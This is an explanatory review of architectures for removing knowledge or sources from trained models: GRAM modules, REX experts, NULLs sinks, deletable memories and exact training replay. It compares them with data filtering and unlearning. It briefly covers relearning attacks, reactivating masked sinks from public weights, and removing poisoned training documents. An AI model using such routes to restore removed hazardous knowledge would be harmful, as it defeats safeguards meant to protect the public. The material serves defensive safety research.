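The first experiment used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. A model with 26 million weights had a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one with none of the four topics and four that each kept just one of them. The table also includes LoRA adapters on a filtered base and MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training that pushes the model towards treating every next token as equally likely on the forget set. All figures are compute ratios.

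| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM is within two points of filtering in every column. Scores on the removed topics stay at 0.77 because children's stories are much alike. LoRA scores lowest on the removed topics, partly because it is worse at stories in general. MaxEnt removed the least to begin with, and almost none of its effect remained after the relearning test.

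The generated stories show what a ratio of 0.77 means in practice. Given an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home, the GRAM model with its alien module on wrote about a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it instead wrote an equally fluent story about tiny robots working in the fields.

The experiments also varied the two probabilities, auxiliary spread and core robustness. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so no setting was best for both. With core robustness at 0, the ratio for general performance was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had not been trained on general text and interfered with performance on it. At 1, the core depended on a running module, and switching all modules off cut the ratio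 to 0.79. Intermediate values gave about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They included general scientific papers in the core data and processed them in the same way as the dangerous ones, because otherwise the modules might have scored well just by learning what a paper looks like.

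GRAM again came close to the filtered models on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. It needed one training run, while filtering needed five. In the relearning test, an attacker could train on 512 passages about a removed subject, about 1.3% of what the module had trained on, for up to 200 passes. GRAM and filtering both resisted relearning well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. This is a small attack, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text or computing power would partly restore knowledge of the subject even in a filtered model.

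Increasing a multiplier on the virology module's output from 0 to 1 raised virology performance smoothly from its level with the module removed to about 0.98, and left general performance unchanged. A developer could in principle use this to give a user partial access to a subject, though it is unclear what partial access to virology would be useful for.

### The case for plain adapters

LoRA did as well as GRAM in this main setting. Training the filtered base model and all four adapters took no more compute than one ordinary training run.

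Adapters have advantages over GRAM. Switching one off leaves none of the labelled virology behind, whereas GRAM's core keeps some of it. The developer can also use ordinary pretraining and standard tools, and can retrain one adapter later without changing the base. In a test at 100 million weights, Roland and colleagues trained LoRA adapters by GRAM's rules and GRAM's extra neurons by fine-tuning. The training procedure accounted for most of the variation and the kind of module made little difference, so GRAM's results don't come from a better kind of module.

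GRAM did better than adapters when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though the four had never run together in training. With all four adapters on, performance fell in every category. If other combinations of modules work as well, one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of the model. A developer who only ever sells virology to virologists and cybersecurity to security firms could load one adapter at a time instead. The adapters' limited capacity might also be a disadvantage with more dangerous text than the 1% used here.

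### When half of the labels are missing

GRAM's advantage was clearest when Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the training data. GRAM ran and trained all its modules on the unlabelled half. With every module off, its compute ratio on the dangerous subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering and LoRA. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

Absorption is the natural explanation, and it fits the earlier results on stories and Spanish. Once the virology module had learned some virology from the labelled half of the papers, the unlabelled half would have mostly strengthened that module. Roland and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have not examined the mechanism inside GRAM itself.

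The experiment differs from the main one in important ways. It used a model with 400 million weights, and GRAM worked well only after the core's feedforward networks were shrunk to 95% of the normal width and each module to 1.25% instead of about 10%. Only the version with every module off was measured, so it is unknown whether such thin modules hold enough virology to be useful to a virologist. Selective gradient masking had trouble with this.

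They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier's misses follow a pattern. It catches the typical virology paper and overlooks unusual documents, such as a forum post or a lab manual in another language. The module might then learn little from the labelled papers that helps with the missed documents. The experiments with "California" and the 20 virology words suggest that absorption can extend beyond the labelled examples, but nobody knows how far. Roland and colleagues list label errors of this kind as an open question in their summary of the work. A developer also wouldn't choose to leave half of the data unlabelled, so the fair comparison is between GRAM and the best filter that could be trained on the same labels.

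### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more data, and the amount of dangerous text was always 1% of the amount of general text. Each time, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because a larger model's progress depends more on specialist text and less on general language.

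Larger models with their modules off are not necessarily safer. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues note that in absolute terms the bigger models are still better than the smaller ones at the subjects they are supposed to lack. Some of the growing resistance to relearning may also reflect an attack that shrank in proportion. The attacker always got about half a million tokens, which was roughly a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest.

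The 5-billion-weight GRAM model did better on virology than the trend predicts because the training program had changed. Large batches don't fit in memory, so the program processes them in pieces and adds up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces of a batch followed the same routing rule, which weakened the modules, and Roland and colleagues compensated by showing the dangerous text three or four times as often. For the largest model, they mixed routing rules across the pieces but did not lower the repetition. A check at 200 million weights supports this explanation. Mixing raised the ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removed subjects at about 0.70. The odd point is probably harmless, but the curve joins two slightly different methods, and Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

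### What GRAM costs and what nobody has tested

A GRAM model with one module on uses about 10% more feedforward weights than an ordinary model. Storing all four modules adds 40%, or about 197 million weights in the 800-million-weight model. To keep the comparison fair, Roland and colleagues shortened GRAM's training so that its total computing matched the ordinary model's. More subjects need more modules, though on the children's stories 20 topics worked nearly as well as four. GRAM suits a handful of broad subjects, while NULLs, a method from the same period, isolates many individual sources.

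All the measurements are of next-token prediction. They don't show whether the model can help someone make a virus, and the models are too small for such a test to be informative. Nobody has checked what happens when a developer turns a GRAM model into an assistant through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. That training might spread the modules' contents into the core or teach the core to rely on the modules. Testing this is the most important missing experiment, because no company's main public product is a raw pretrained model.

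Some dangerous subjects may also overlap too much with harmless ones to be removed cleanly. Much of the knowledge needed to make a bioweapon is ordinary biology. A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge or learn it from papers that a user pastes into the prompt. Commenters discussed this objection when Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted the work on the forum LessWrong. One reply was that a company running the model on its own servers could watch for such prompts, and that supplying millions of tokens of virology with every question is expensive. Such monitoring doesn't help once the weights are public.

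GRAM is not in any of Anthropic's production models, and Anthropic writes that "we're not sure it ever will be". Roland and colleagues mention the engineering effort and added complexity as reasons a developer might not use it.

### Moving knowledge after pretraining (REX)

GRAM does not help developers whose models have already finished pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), published by Shanghai AI Laboratory in October, describes a method for that case called REX (relocating into removable experts). REX adds a few new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model and is meant to gather the model's hazardous knowledge in them.

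First, the developer counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. An expert that handles 12% of hazardous tokens and 3% of general ones is a better candidate for copying than one that handles 30% and 29%, since the router uses the second about equally for both. In each layer, the developer copies the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. The copies become the removable experts, and the developer weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.

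Further training then separates the two groups of experts. Hazardous text can update only the removable experts, and general text only the original ones. The removable experts are off while the model processes general text, so it learns to handle that text without them. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the removable experts and to keep general tokens away from them. "Relocation" overstates what this does, because in four of the six experiments the settings kept the removable experts' weights fixed. These copies only preserved what they had inherited while the originals forgot it.

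Deleting the removable experts leaves some hazardous knowledge in the attention weights and other shared parts, which never changed during this training. Jin and colleagues therefore finish by lightly applying RMU to the remaining weights. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions from WMDP for three models with roughly 26 to 35 billion weights, where guessing gives 25%.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
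|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU only, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| Experts deleted and RMU, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The same, but with the experts attached during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

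RMU causes most of the immediate drop in score, and deleting the experts makes the drop last longer. In Intern-S2, removing the same number of original experts at random left the score at 78.9, almost where it started, so the deletion does target the right experts. The results were better still on cybersecurity questions, where Qwen3.5's score fell from 57.6 to 28.2 and was 27.3 after fine-tuning with the experts attached.

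Jin and colleagues emphasise that deleting the experts takes 48.4 points off Qwen3.5's biology score and less than three off its general knowledge. Both figures compare the treated model with and without those experts. Compared with the original model, general knowledge on MMLU fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2, whereas RMU alone lowered it by less than a point. The loss was concentrated in biology and health, where the score dropped from 86.9 to 66.9, enough for a medical student using the public version to notice.

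Jin and colleagues emphasize the result in the table's last row, which applies to a developer who fine-tunes the complete model before release. Hazardous knowledge learned in that fine-tuning tends to go into the removable experts, so removing them removes it too. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so the row above is a better guide to what happens when they fine-tune it. In that row, Qwen3.5's score rises back to 63.0, recovering about 60% of what it had lost, after training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions from which Jin and colleagues had removed the life sciences. They don't report a test of relearning from hazardous text, which GRAM and the filtered models passed at a small scale. An attacker would start with hazardous text.

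## Removing single sources from a language model (NULLs)

GRAM handles a few broad subjects, and FlexOlmo gives each contributor an expert. Neither suits a developer who trains on millions of web pages and can't predict which ones people will ask to have removed. English Wikipedia has about 6 million articles. Giving each one an expert the size of FlexOlmo's would take 26 quadrillion weights, and even the 125-megabyte adapters from the earlier example would fill 750 terabytes. Each module would also learn very little from the text of a single article.

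In June 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published NULLs (natively unlearnable large language models), a design for language models from which single sources can be removed. The developer trains one network on all the sources but reserves part of it for details that only one source contains. To remove a source, the developer switches off the neurons assigned to it, without retraining or using the rest of the data.

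### A mask for each source

NULLs has two groups of neurons. The shared neurons process every text, and each source also uses a small selection of the others, called sinks. The training program uses the source's identifier to compute a mask, which lists the active sinks, so the same sinks are active every time the source appears. Sinks outside the mask output zero and learn nothing from that source.

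In the Wikipedia experiment, the model had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, of which each article activated 100. The number of possible masks is

8000! / (100! × 7900!) ≈ 10^232

so there is no danger of running out. Two random masks also have little in common. Each of one article's 100 sinks has a 100 in 8,000 chance of being in the other article's mask, so the average overlap is

100 × 100 / 8000 = 1.25 sinks

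Two articles rarely share more than a few sinks, and about 28% of pairs share none. But each of the 6 million articles has 100 sinks from a pool of only 8,000, so about 75,000 articles share each sink.

### Why details settle in the sinks

Training on an article updates the shared neurons and the article's sinks at the same time, and no label marks which facts are unique to that article. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) explains why the unique facts end up in the sinks. It is an earlier study, by the same three researchers, of texts that models memorise word for word.

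They argue that grammar and common facts survive interference because they appear in many texts, so training on one text reinforces what the network learned from another. When a detail appears in only one text, training on other texts gradually overwrites it, and the network has to learn it again the next time that text appears. Sinks are off during most other texts, so they keep the detail for longer. Once the sinks supply it, training pushes the shared neurons less to relearn it, as in absorption.

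Ghosal and colleagues prove limits on how much each group of neurons retains in a simplified one-layer model. The limits have roughly this form:

retained = gain × k − loss × (N − k) × p

Here k is the number of times the text appears, N is the total number of training steps, and p is the share of other texts that activate the same neurons. Suppose the text appears 10 times among 10,000 steps on other texts, each appearance adds 1 unit, and each step on another text that activates the same neurons removes 0.001. Shared neurons have p = 1, so they lose all 10 units they gained. Sinks with p = 0.0125 lose only 0.125 units and keep 9.875.

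Ghosal and colleagues tried a stricter separation. They masked gradients, much as Cloud and colleagues do, so that repeated stories updated only one set of neurons (the memorising neurons) and all other stories updated only the rest (the general neurons). The model learned more slowly because the general neurons weren't trained on the repeated stories. Deleting the memorising neurons also worsened its predictions on new stories, and the damage grew as training went on, because the two sets had adapted to each other. For example, if the memorising neurons add 3 to a prediction that should be 10, the general neurons learn to add 7, and they still add 7 after the deletion. This is less likely with sinks, because each sink is usually off and the shared neurons can't come to depend on it.

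The 2025 design only partly worked. Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text and repeated children's stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on the memorised stories and the loss on new ones, so much of the memorisation may have remained in the shared neurons. The models performed about as well on new stories as models trained in the ordinary way. In their smaller experiments, each text activated 30% of the sinks, compared with 1.25% in NULLs, so there should be much less interference with the details stored in NULLs.

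### Removing a Wikipedia article

To test NULLs, the researchers trained models with 1 billion weights, treating each of the roughly 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. They then switched off an article's sinks and compared the resulting model with one retrained without the article.

An article about a small village may be the only source for the year its bridge opened. The village's region may also appear in the article on that region, and a model might infer the local language from articles on neighbouring villages. With the village's sinks off, a NULLs model should lose the year but keep the region and the language. In the experiment, facts unique to an article disappeared, while shared and inferred facts survived, as they did in the retrained model.

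The researchers also varied the size of the pool, using a quarter of Wikipedia. When masks overlapped more, the model learned fewer unique facts and the gap between it and the retrained model widened slightly, which suggests that some details had leaked into the shared neurons. They measured recall of unique facts with a score that compares the probability of the right answer with that of wrong ones. Raising the number of active sinks per article from 50 to 250 at the same overlap increased this score from about 1 to 5.8, with no consistent effect on removal. Using more sinks per article without increasing the overlap requires a larger pool. At 1.25% overlap, 250 active sinks would require a pool of 20,000.

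### The Harry Potter test

A second experiment removed a much larger source. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens from ordinary web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 groups by similarity, gave each group its own mask, and treated the books as one more group. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

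With the books' sinks off, the model predicted text from the books about as badly as the comparison model did, and it did no better on 200 fill-in-the-blank questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, it continued with Hogwarts and Madame Maxime when the sinks were on, but wrote about a city council when they were off. An automated search for prompts that draw out passages from the books was no more successful than with the comparison model.

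NULLs differed most clearly from post-hoc unlearning in the relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned several models on part of the books and measured the loss on another part. Within 10 steps, fine-tuning reversed the unlearning from NPO (negative preference optimization), which trains a finished model to make the unwanted text less likely. NULLs with the sinks off relearned at nearly the same speed as the model that had never trained on the books.

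This is good evidence that the neurons still running retained little about the books, though the test was fairly easy. The books are unlike most web text and made up a single source. The model also trained on fewer than four tokens per weight, versus about 140 for FlexOlmo's public model, and even with the sinks on, its Harry Potter prose was barely coherent. A model with more training might learn more about the books from reviews and fan sites. Those would be in other sources, so what it learned from them would remain after the removal.

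### The effect on general ability

The researchers compared NULLs with a standard model with the same number of weights on four multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Guessing | NULLs | Standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.434 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.50 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 0.50 | 0.643 | 0.645 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.25 | 0.639 | 0.631 |
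| Average | about 0.38 | 0.560 | 0.555 |

The averages differ by 0.005, well within the standard deviation of 0.013, so NULLs did no measurable harm. But both models are close to guessing on Winogrande, and tests that weak models mostly fail don't provide much evidence about how a design would harm a strong one. The tests also don't target the ability to combine details from several sources, which NULLs seems most likely to damage.

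### Switching off is not erasing

Disabling a mask changes no weights. The 100 sinks still contain what they learned from the article, and the shared neurons were also trained on it. NULLs therefore approximates retraining and is not exact unlearning.

Anyone who has the weights and can compute the mask can switch the article back on. An attacker would need to try only the 6 million identifiers, not all 10^232 possible masks. Adding a secret key to the calculation would make this harder, but an attacker who had a few sentences from the article could still search for sinks that make those sentences easier to predict. The relearning test does not cover this attack, because the books' sinks stayed off throughout. NULLs therefore suits a company that keeps its weights private better than one that publishes them.

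The obvious remedy is to set the weights of those 100 sinks permanently to zero. This would take an average of 1.25 sinks from every other article, which would hardly matter once. However, the losses add up. After K random removals, the share of the pool that the developer has destroyed is

1 − (1 − 0.0125)^K

Six removals would destroy 7% of the pool, 55 would destroy half, and 366 would destroy 99%. Bourtoule and colleagues estimated one removal request per million, so we would expect six requests for Wikipedia's 6 million articles. Zeroing might be acceptable there if requests were that rare. But a single publisher withdrawing a few hundred articles would wipe out nearly all the unique facts in the model.

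A developer could instead disable masks as requests arrive and leave the data out of the next full training run. This would change the model's behaviour quickly, but the developer would still have weights influenced by the data until the retrained model replaced them. That may not satisfy a regulator who has ordered those weights deleted.

### Finding the right source for a question

During training, each article has an identifier that determines which sinks to activate. A user's question has no identifier, so the system has to infer which sinks to use. NULLs stores an embedding for each source (a list of numbers that represents its content), computed by averaging over the source's training text. It computes a similar list for the user's input and activates the sinks of the closest source. After a source is removed, the system must skip it and use the next closest one, as the researchers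 did when they measured what remained.

If the system guesses the wrong article, the model loses access to the details it needs. AdapterSwap's retrieval model often picked the wrong adapter even with only 21 websites to choose from. Choosing among 6 million articles is probably harder, although confusing two articles on nearly the same subject may do little harm. When the NULLs researchers varied the pool size, they activated the correct article's sinks directly, so those scores do not show how much wrong guesses would reduce performance.

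A question may also need more than one source. To say which of two villages has the older church, the model might need a date from each village's article, but NULLs activates only one article's sinks. The researchers leave such questions to future work. It is unclear how well activating both sets of sinks would work, because the model has only trained with one set at a time.

### Deciding in advance what counts as a source

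The developer has to define the sources before training, which determines what can be removed later. The researchers suggest that sources might be defined by publisher or author for copyright, and as single documents for privacy. They tested only documents and groups of similar texts as sources, and every removal request in their tests matched a source defined beforehand. How to handle requests that match no source remains unsolved.

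If the sources are publishers, the developer can't remove one article without removing everything else from that publisher. Smaller sources allow finer removal, but the interference argument suggests that switching off several hundred of them together would leave a lot behind, because facts that recur across sources collect in the shared neurons. If each Harry Potter book had been its own source, all seven would have taught the model about Hogwarts, and much of that knowledge would probably have survived after the developer switched off all seven masks. Similarly, if 40 news reports mention the same person and each report is its own source, removing all 40 would probably leave more knowledge of that person in the model than removing a single source that contained them all.

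Copies are also a problem, as they are in SISA. If 50 websites carry the same agency report under 50 identifiers, the report trains 50 sets of sinks and trains the shared neurons 50 times. The developer has to find the copies before training and give them a common identifier. Near-copies, such as a lightly edited report, are harder to find than exact ones. Ghosal and colleagues tested how many wrong identifiers the method can tolerate by randomly changing the identifiers of repeated stories. Isolation still worked when 10% of the appearances had the wrong identifier, but was much weaker at 50%.

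Like GRAM, NULLs has not been through post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning). Ordinary fine-tuning would change the shared neurons and could move details into them from any active sinks. So far, the researchers have only proposed adding a penalty that keeps the sources separate during this stage, and assigning sinks to users' fine-tuning data, perhaps even on top of an ordinary base model.

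### Deleting keys from a memory

Sinks can't be erased cleanly because sources share them. A different design stores what is specific to each training example in a separate memory entry, which the developer can delete. Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues built an image classifier of this kind, called MUNKEY, in *Models Designed to Forget* (2026).

The memory holds a key and a token for every training picture. The key is a fixed description of the picture from a separate frozen network, and the token is a list of 128 numbers learned during the classifier's training. The classifier takes the picture and its token as input. In some training steps, the program hides one of the two or replaces the token with the average token of similar pictures, so that the classifier doesn't depend on either. To classify a new picture, the system finds the four closest keys, runs the classifier once with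 each of their tokens, and averages the results. To forget a picture, the developer deletes its key and token.

Deletion takes almost no time, while the post-hoc methods in the comparison took between 23 seconds and 32 minutes. Laguna and colleagues measured how far each method was from a retrained model by averaging the differences in three kinds of accuracy and in the success of an attack that guesses whether a picture was in the training data. When 10% of the pictures were removed, MUNKEY's average difference was 0.56 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.27 on a set of skin photographs, compared with 2.71 and 2.93 for the best post-hoc methods. When only 2% of the skin photographs were removed, MUNKEY was better by just 0.04 points, far less than the variation between runs.

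Unlike a sink, a token belongs to one picture, so deleting it doesn't harm the tokens of other pictures. But the classifier's own weights were also trained on every picture, and deleting a token leaves them unchanged. Laguna and colleagues say they have evidence from attacks but no formal guarantee. When they ran the classifier without its memory, the attack did little better than guessing, though a stronger attack might do better. The frozen network that makes the keys must not have been trained on the pictures either, and they tested this case with a network trained on a separate fifth of the data. The memory grows with each picture added. The pool of sinks in NULLs can stay the same size, but NULLs also has to store an embedding for every source.

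Language models can use a similar memory for facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a model that looks up facts in a database as it writes. During pretraining, the facts appear in the text but the model isn't trained to predict them, which discourages memorisation. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to free-form text. Its memory for Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, each linked to the document it came from, so a developer could delete all the entries from one document.

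Training this model so that sources could be removed later also made it better at answering factual questions. With 360 million weights, it correctly answered 21.2% of a set of hard questions, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. After Feldman and colleagues deleted the entries about a set of invented authors, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned about them. However, with lookups blocked, the model still completed 27.4% of factual sentences correctly on one test, down from 47.4%. Some of these may be good guesses, but the figure is too high to assume that all knowledge has moved from the weights to the memory.

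A deleted fact can also come back through another entry. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, ran 12,228 deletion tests on the original version of the design. The model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time with lookups off, 0.7% with lookups on and the standard database, and 13.6% with lookups on and a database they filled with similar entries. For example, after they deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model found it in an entry on the seat of government. The 0.11% may understate what the weights contain, because with lookups off the system returned "unknown" to the model, which was trained to copy whatever it receives.

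Whether the second entry is a failure depends on the request. If it came from another document that the developer is allowed to keep, the model can still give the answer, just as a NULLs model can keep a village's region. If someone wants a private fact removed entirely, the developer has to find every entry that implies it. Raeesi and Roed suggest also deleting entries whose embeddings are close to that of the deleted one, although this could remove harmless facts too.

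Post-training is also an open problem for the model in *Co-LMLM*, which finds a fact by comparing its internal state with stored keys that it produced after pretraining. Fine-tuning changes that state, so the old keys may no longer match, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt them. Rebuilding the index would mean running the fine-tuned model over all the documents again.

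## Replaying training from a log and a checkpoint

The designs described so far divide a model into parts, or add parts to it, so that the developer can later remove one. Replay works with an ordinary model. The developer saves checkpoints during training and keeps a log of every step. When some data must be removed, they load a checkpoint from before the model first trained on it and repeat the rest of the training without that data.

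*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, August 2025, later revised) develops this method in detail and tests whether a replay produces the right weights, bit for bit. The method doesn't work for a model whose training wasn't logged.

### What the log records

The log has a 32-byte record for each microbatch. When a batch is too large for memory, the program splits it into microbatches and updates the weights only after processing the last one.

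| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the examples' identifiers | 8 | Checks that the same examples come in the same order |
| Random seed | 8 | Reproduces the random choices |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets the size of the step |
| Number of the optimizer step | 4 | Assigns the microbatch to its update |
| Length of the microbatch | 2 | Checks its size |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
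| Checksum | 4 | Detects a damaged record |

The text itself sits in a separate file. Another file, the manifest, lists the identifiers of the examples in each microbatch.

The toy network from earlier, whose single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in its data, shows why all this has to match. If the network trains on 4 and then on 10, the weight ends at 6, or at 4 if the learning rate halves before the second step. In the opposite order, with the learning rate unchanged, it ends at 4.5. If both numbers are in one batch, the weight moves halfway towards their average and ends at 3.5. The seed matters whenever training involves chance, for example when the program switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step.

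A checkpoint also has to include the optimizer's internal state, because two models with the same weights but different running averages of past gradients will diverge at the next update. Abdullah X therefore counts a replay as exact only if both the weights and the optimizer state match. The software and hardware must be the same too, because PyTorch, the standard training library, doesn't guarantee identical results across versions or devices.

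### Dummies in place of deleted examples

To delete some examples, the developer first makes a new copy of the training text without them. The developer then uses the manifest to find the first step that used any of them, and loads the last checkpoint saved before that step. From there, the program follows the log, replacing each deleted example with a fixed dummy text that has a weight of zero and so adds nothing to the loss. The program never looks up the deleted text, so the developer can erase it before the replay.

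Replaying training without the removed examples only works if the program adds up the losses in a batch instead of averaging them. Suppose a batch of four examples produces gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the last example must be removed. The sum drops from 20 to 12, and the other three contribute exactly what they did before. If the program averaged over the remaining examples, it would weight each of their gradients by a third instead of a quarter.

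If a deletion removes every example in an update, the program skips that update. Even with a gradient of zero, the usual optimizer, AdamW, would change the weights, because it keeps moving them in the direction of earlier steps and shrinks them slightly each time.

### The same data, a different model

A developer who retrains without the deleted examples would normally repack the remaining ones into full batches, whereas a replay keeps them in their original batches. Suppose the original batches were ABCD and EFGH, and B must be deleted. A replay trains on ACD, then EFGH. Repacking gives ACDE, then FGH and the next example, so every later batch changes. With many deletions, repacking also reduces the number of updates, which shifts the learning-rate schedule.

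Both procedures leave out B but produce different weights. On a small model, Pythia 160M, Abdullah X compared dummies, repacking, and dropping the deleted rows from their microbatches without filling the gaps. Only the dummies reproduced the target, and they did so in all four tests. The repacked model's distance from the target (the square root of the summed squared differences between weights) was 3.24 after removing 20 of 20,256 examples and 3.19 after removing 1,013. Since removing 50 times as many examples barely changed the distance, most of it probably comes from the changed batches and not from the missing text. The distance doesn't show that either model is better.

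"The model trained without this data" could therefore mean several different models, so a developer who promises an exact result has to name the procedure that defines it. Bourtoule and colleagues ask for the same distribution of models that retraining would give. Replay reproduces one particular run, with gaps where the deleted examples were. The result depends on where those examples were in the run, but not on what they contained. That is probably harmless, but it is not the same as a fresh retraining, which a developer may have promised.

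### Three exact replays

Abdullah X tested the method on two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B, each on a single graphics processor (GPU). The Pythia models trained on Wikipedia passages, and the Llama model trained on questions and answers about invented authors. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Examples | Removed | Original run | Replay without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 20,256 | 1,013 | 370 | 311 |
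| Pythia 2.8B | 20,256 | 1,013 | 3,183 | 3,136 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4,000, seen five times | 400 | 1,723 | 1,715 |

Every replay matched its target exactly, including all 2,775,208,960 weights of the largest model. The target came from a separate run that still had the deleted text on disk but gave it no weight in training. The replay and the target run shared much of their code, so a mistake there could have gone unnoticed. Replays with nothing removed also reproduced the original models exactly, which is good evidence that the log is complete.

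All three models had already finished pretraining when the logging began, so the method can remove only what they learned in the short extra training that followed. Each test also covered only one deletion request, whereas a real service would receive one after another.

The Llama test is weak evidence about forgetting, because the model had hardly learned the material. The model assigned an average probability of 0.165 to correct answers about the authors who stayed in the data, compared with 0.880 for a standard model trained on them. For the deleted authors, the probability was 0.168 before the replay and 0.167 after it. The experiment does show that the arithmetic is right, which is all Abdullah X claims.

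For Pythia 2.8B, the log and manifest took 4.1 megabytes, or 0.037% of one 11.1-gigabyte checkpoint. The percentage is low partly because the run was short. The log grows with every microbatch, while a checkpoint stays the same size. On Pythia 160M, the two files took 256 bytes per microbatch of four examples. At that rate, a pretraining run on 400 billion tokens, in sequences of 4,096, would need about 6 gigabytes, which is still very little compared with the checkpoints.

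### Why scattered deletions cost nearly the whole run

The 2.8B replay was only 47 seconds faster than the original run. The same limitation applies to any method that restarts from a checkpoint.

Suppose m examples at random positions have to go, in a run that uses each example once. Their positions divide the run into m + 1 stretches: one before the first deleted example, one after the last, and the rest in between. No stretch is special, so all have the same expected length, which is 1/(m + 1) of the run. The developer can keep only the first stretch, because everything after it built on a deleted example. The expected share to repeat is therefore

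1 − 1/(m + 1) = m/(m + 1)

Replaying training after one deletion repeats half of the run on average, and after 20 deletions it repeats 95%. Removing the 250 poisoned documents in the attack by Souly and colleagues would mean repeating 99.6% of the run if they were scattered at random. With 1,013 deletions the expected share is 99.9%, and in the 2.8B test the first deleted example appeared at step 2 of 1,266, so the replay started from the beginning.

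The formula assumes a checkpoint immediately before the first deleted example, so real replays cost somewhat more. Repeated passes over the data are much worse, since every example appears in the first pass. With E passes, the expected share is

1 − 1/(E(m + 1))

For a model that goes through its data five times, as Llama did, a single deletion costs 90%.

Replay takes much less computing if the developer waits for deletion requests to accumulate. Handling 20 deletions together takes 95% of the computing of one full training run, while replaying after each one takes about ten full runs in total. SISA with 20 shards would need about one full run in total for 20 separate deletions, and somewhat less with slicing. Replay uses more computing than SISA in that case, but it produces one model trained on all the data, which avoids the accuracy loss from sharding.

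### Put suspect data last

Position matters more than quantity. Abdullah X removed four different sets of examples from Pythia 160M, with a checkpoint every 250 steps.

| Examples removed | Position in the run | Restart at step | Share of the run repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early | 0 | 100% |
| 203 | Middle | 250 | 80.3% |
| 203 | Late | 750 | 40.8% |
| 1,013 | Random | 0 | 100% |

Removing 20 early examples required replaying more than twice as much training as removing 203 late ones. A developer should therefore put the data most likely to cause trouble in one block at the end of training, with a checkpoint just before it. If that block is 5% of the run, 20 deletions from it require replaying at most 5% of the run instead of 95%. S3T follows the same rule by leaving the slices most likely to receive deletion requests until the end of training.

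Ordering the data this way requires guessing which data will need to be removed. Text under a disputed licence, or from users who may change their minds, is easy to identify. Poisoned documents are harder to spot, though a developer could at least put the least trusted websites near the end. The order may also affect what the model learns. The learning rate is usually low late in training, so each document changes the weights less, but there is also less later text to overwrite its effect. Abdullah X did not measure the effect on quality.

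If the suspect block comes at the end of pretraining, the developer must still repeat all the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning is awkward to replay because the model generates the responses it trains on. The logged responses came from a model that had been trained on the deleted data, so reusing them could bring back some of that data's influence. If the new model generates its own responses, the run no longer follows the log, and the developer needs another definition of the exact result.

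### Deterministic training on many processors

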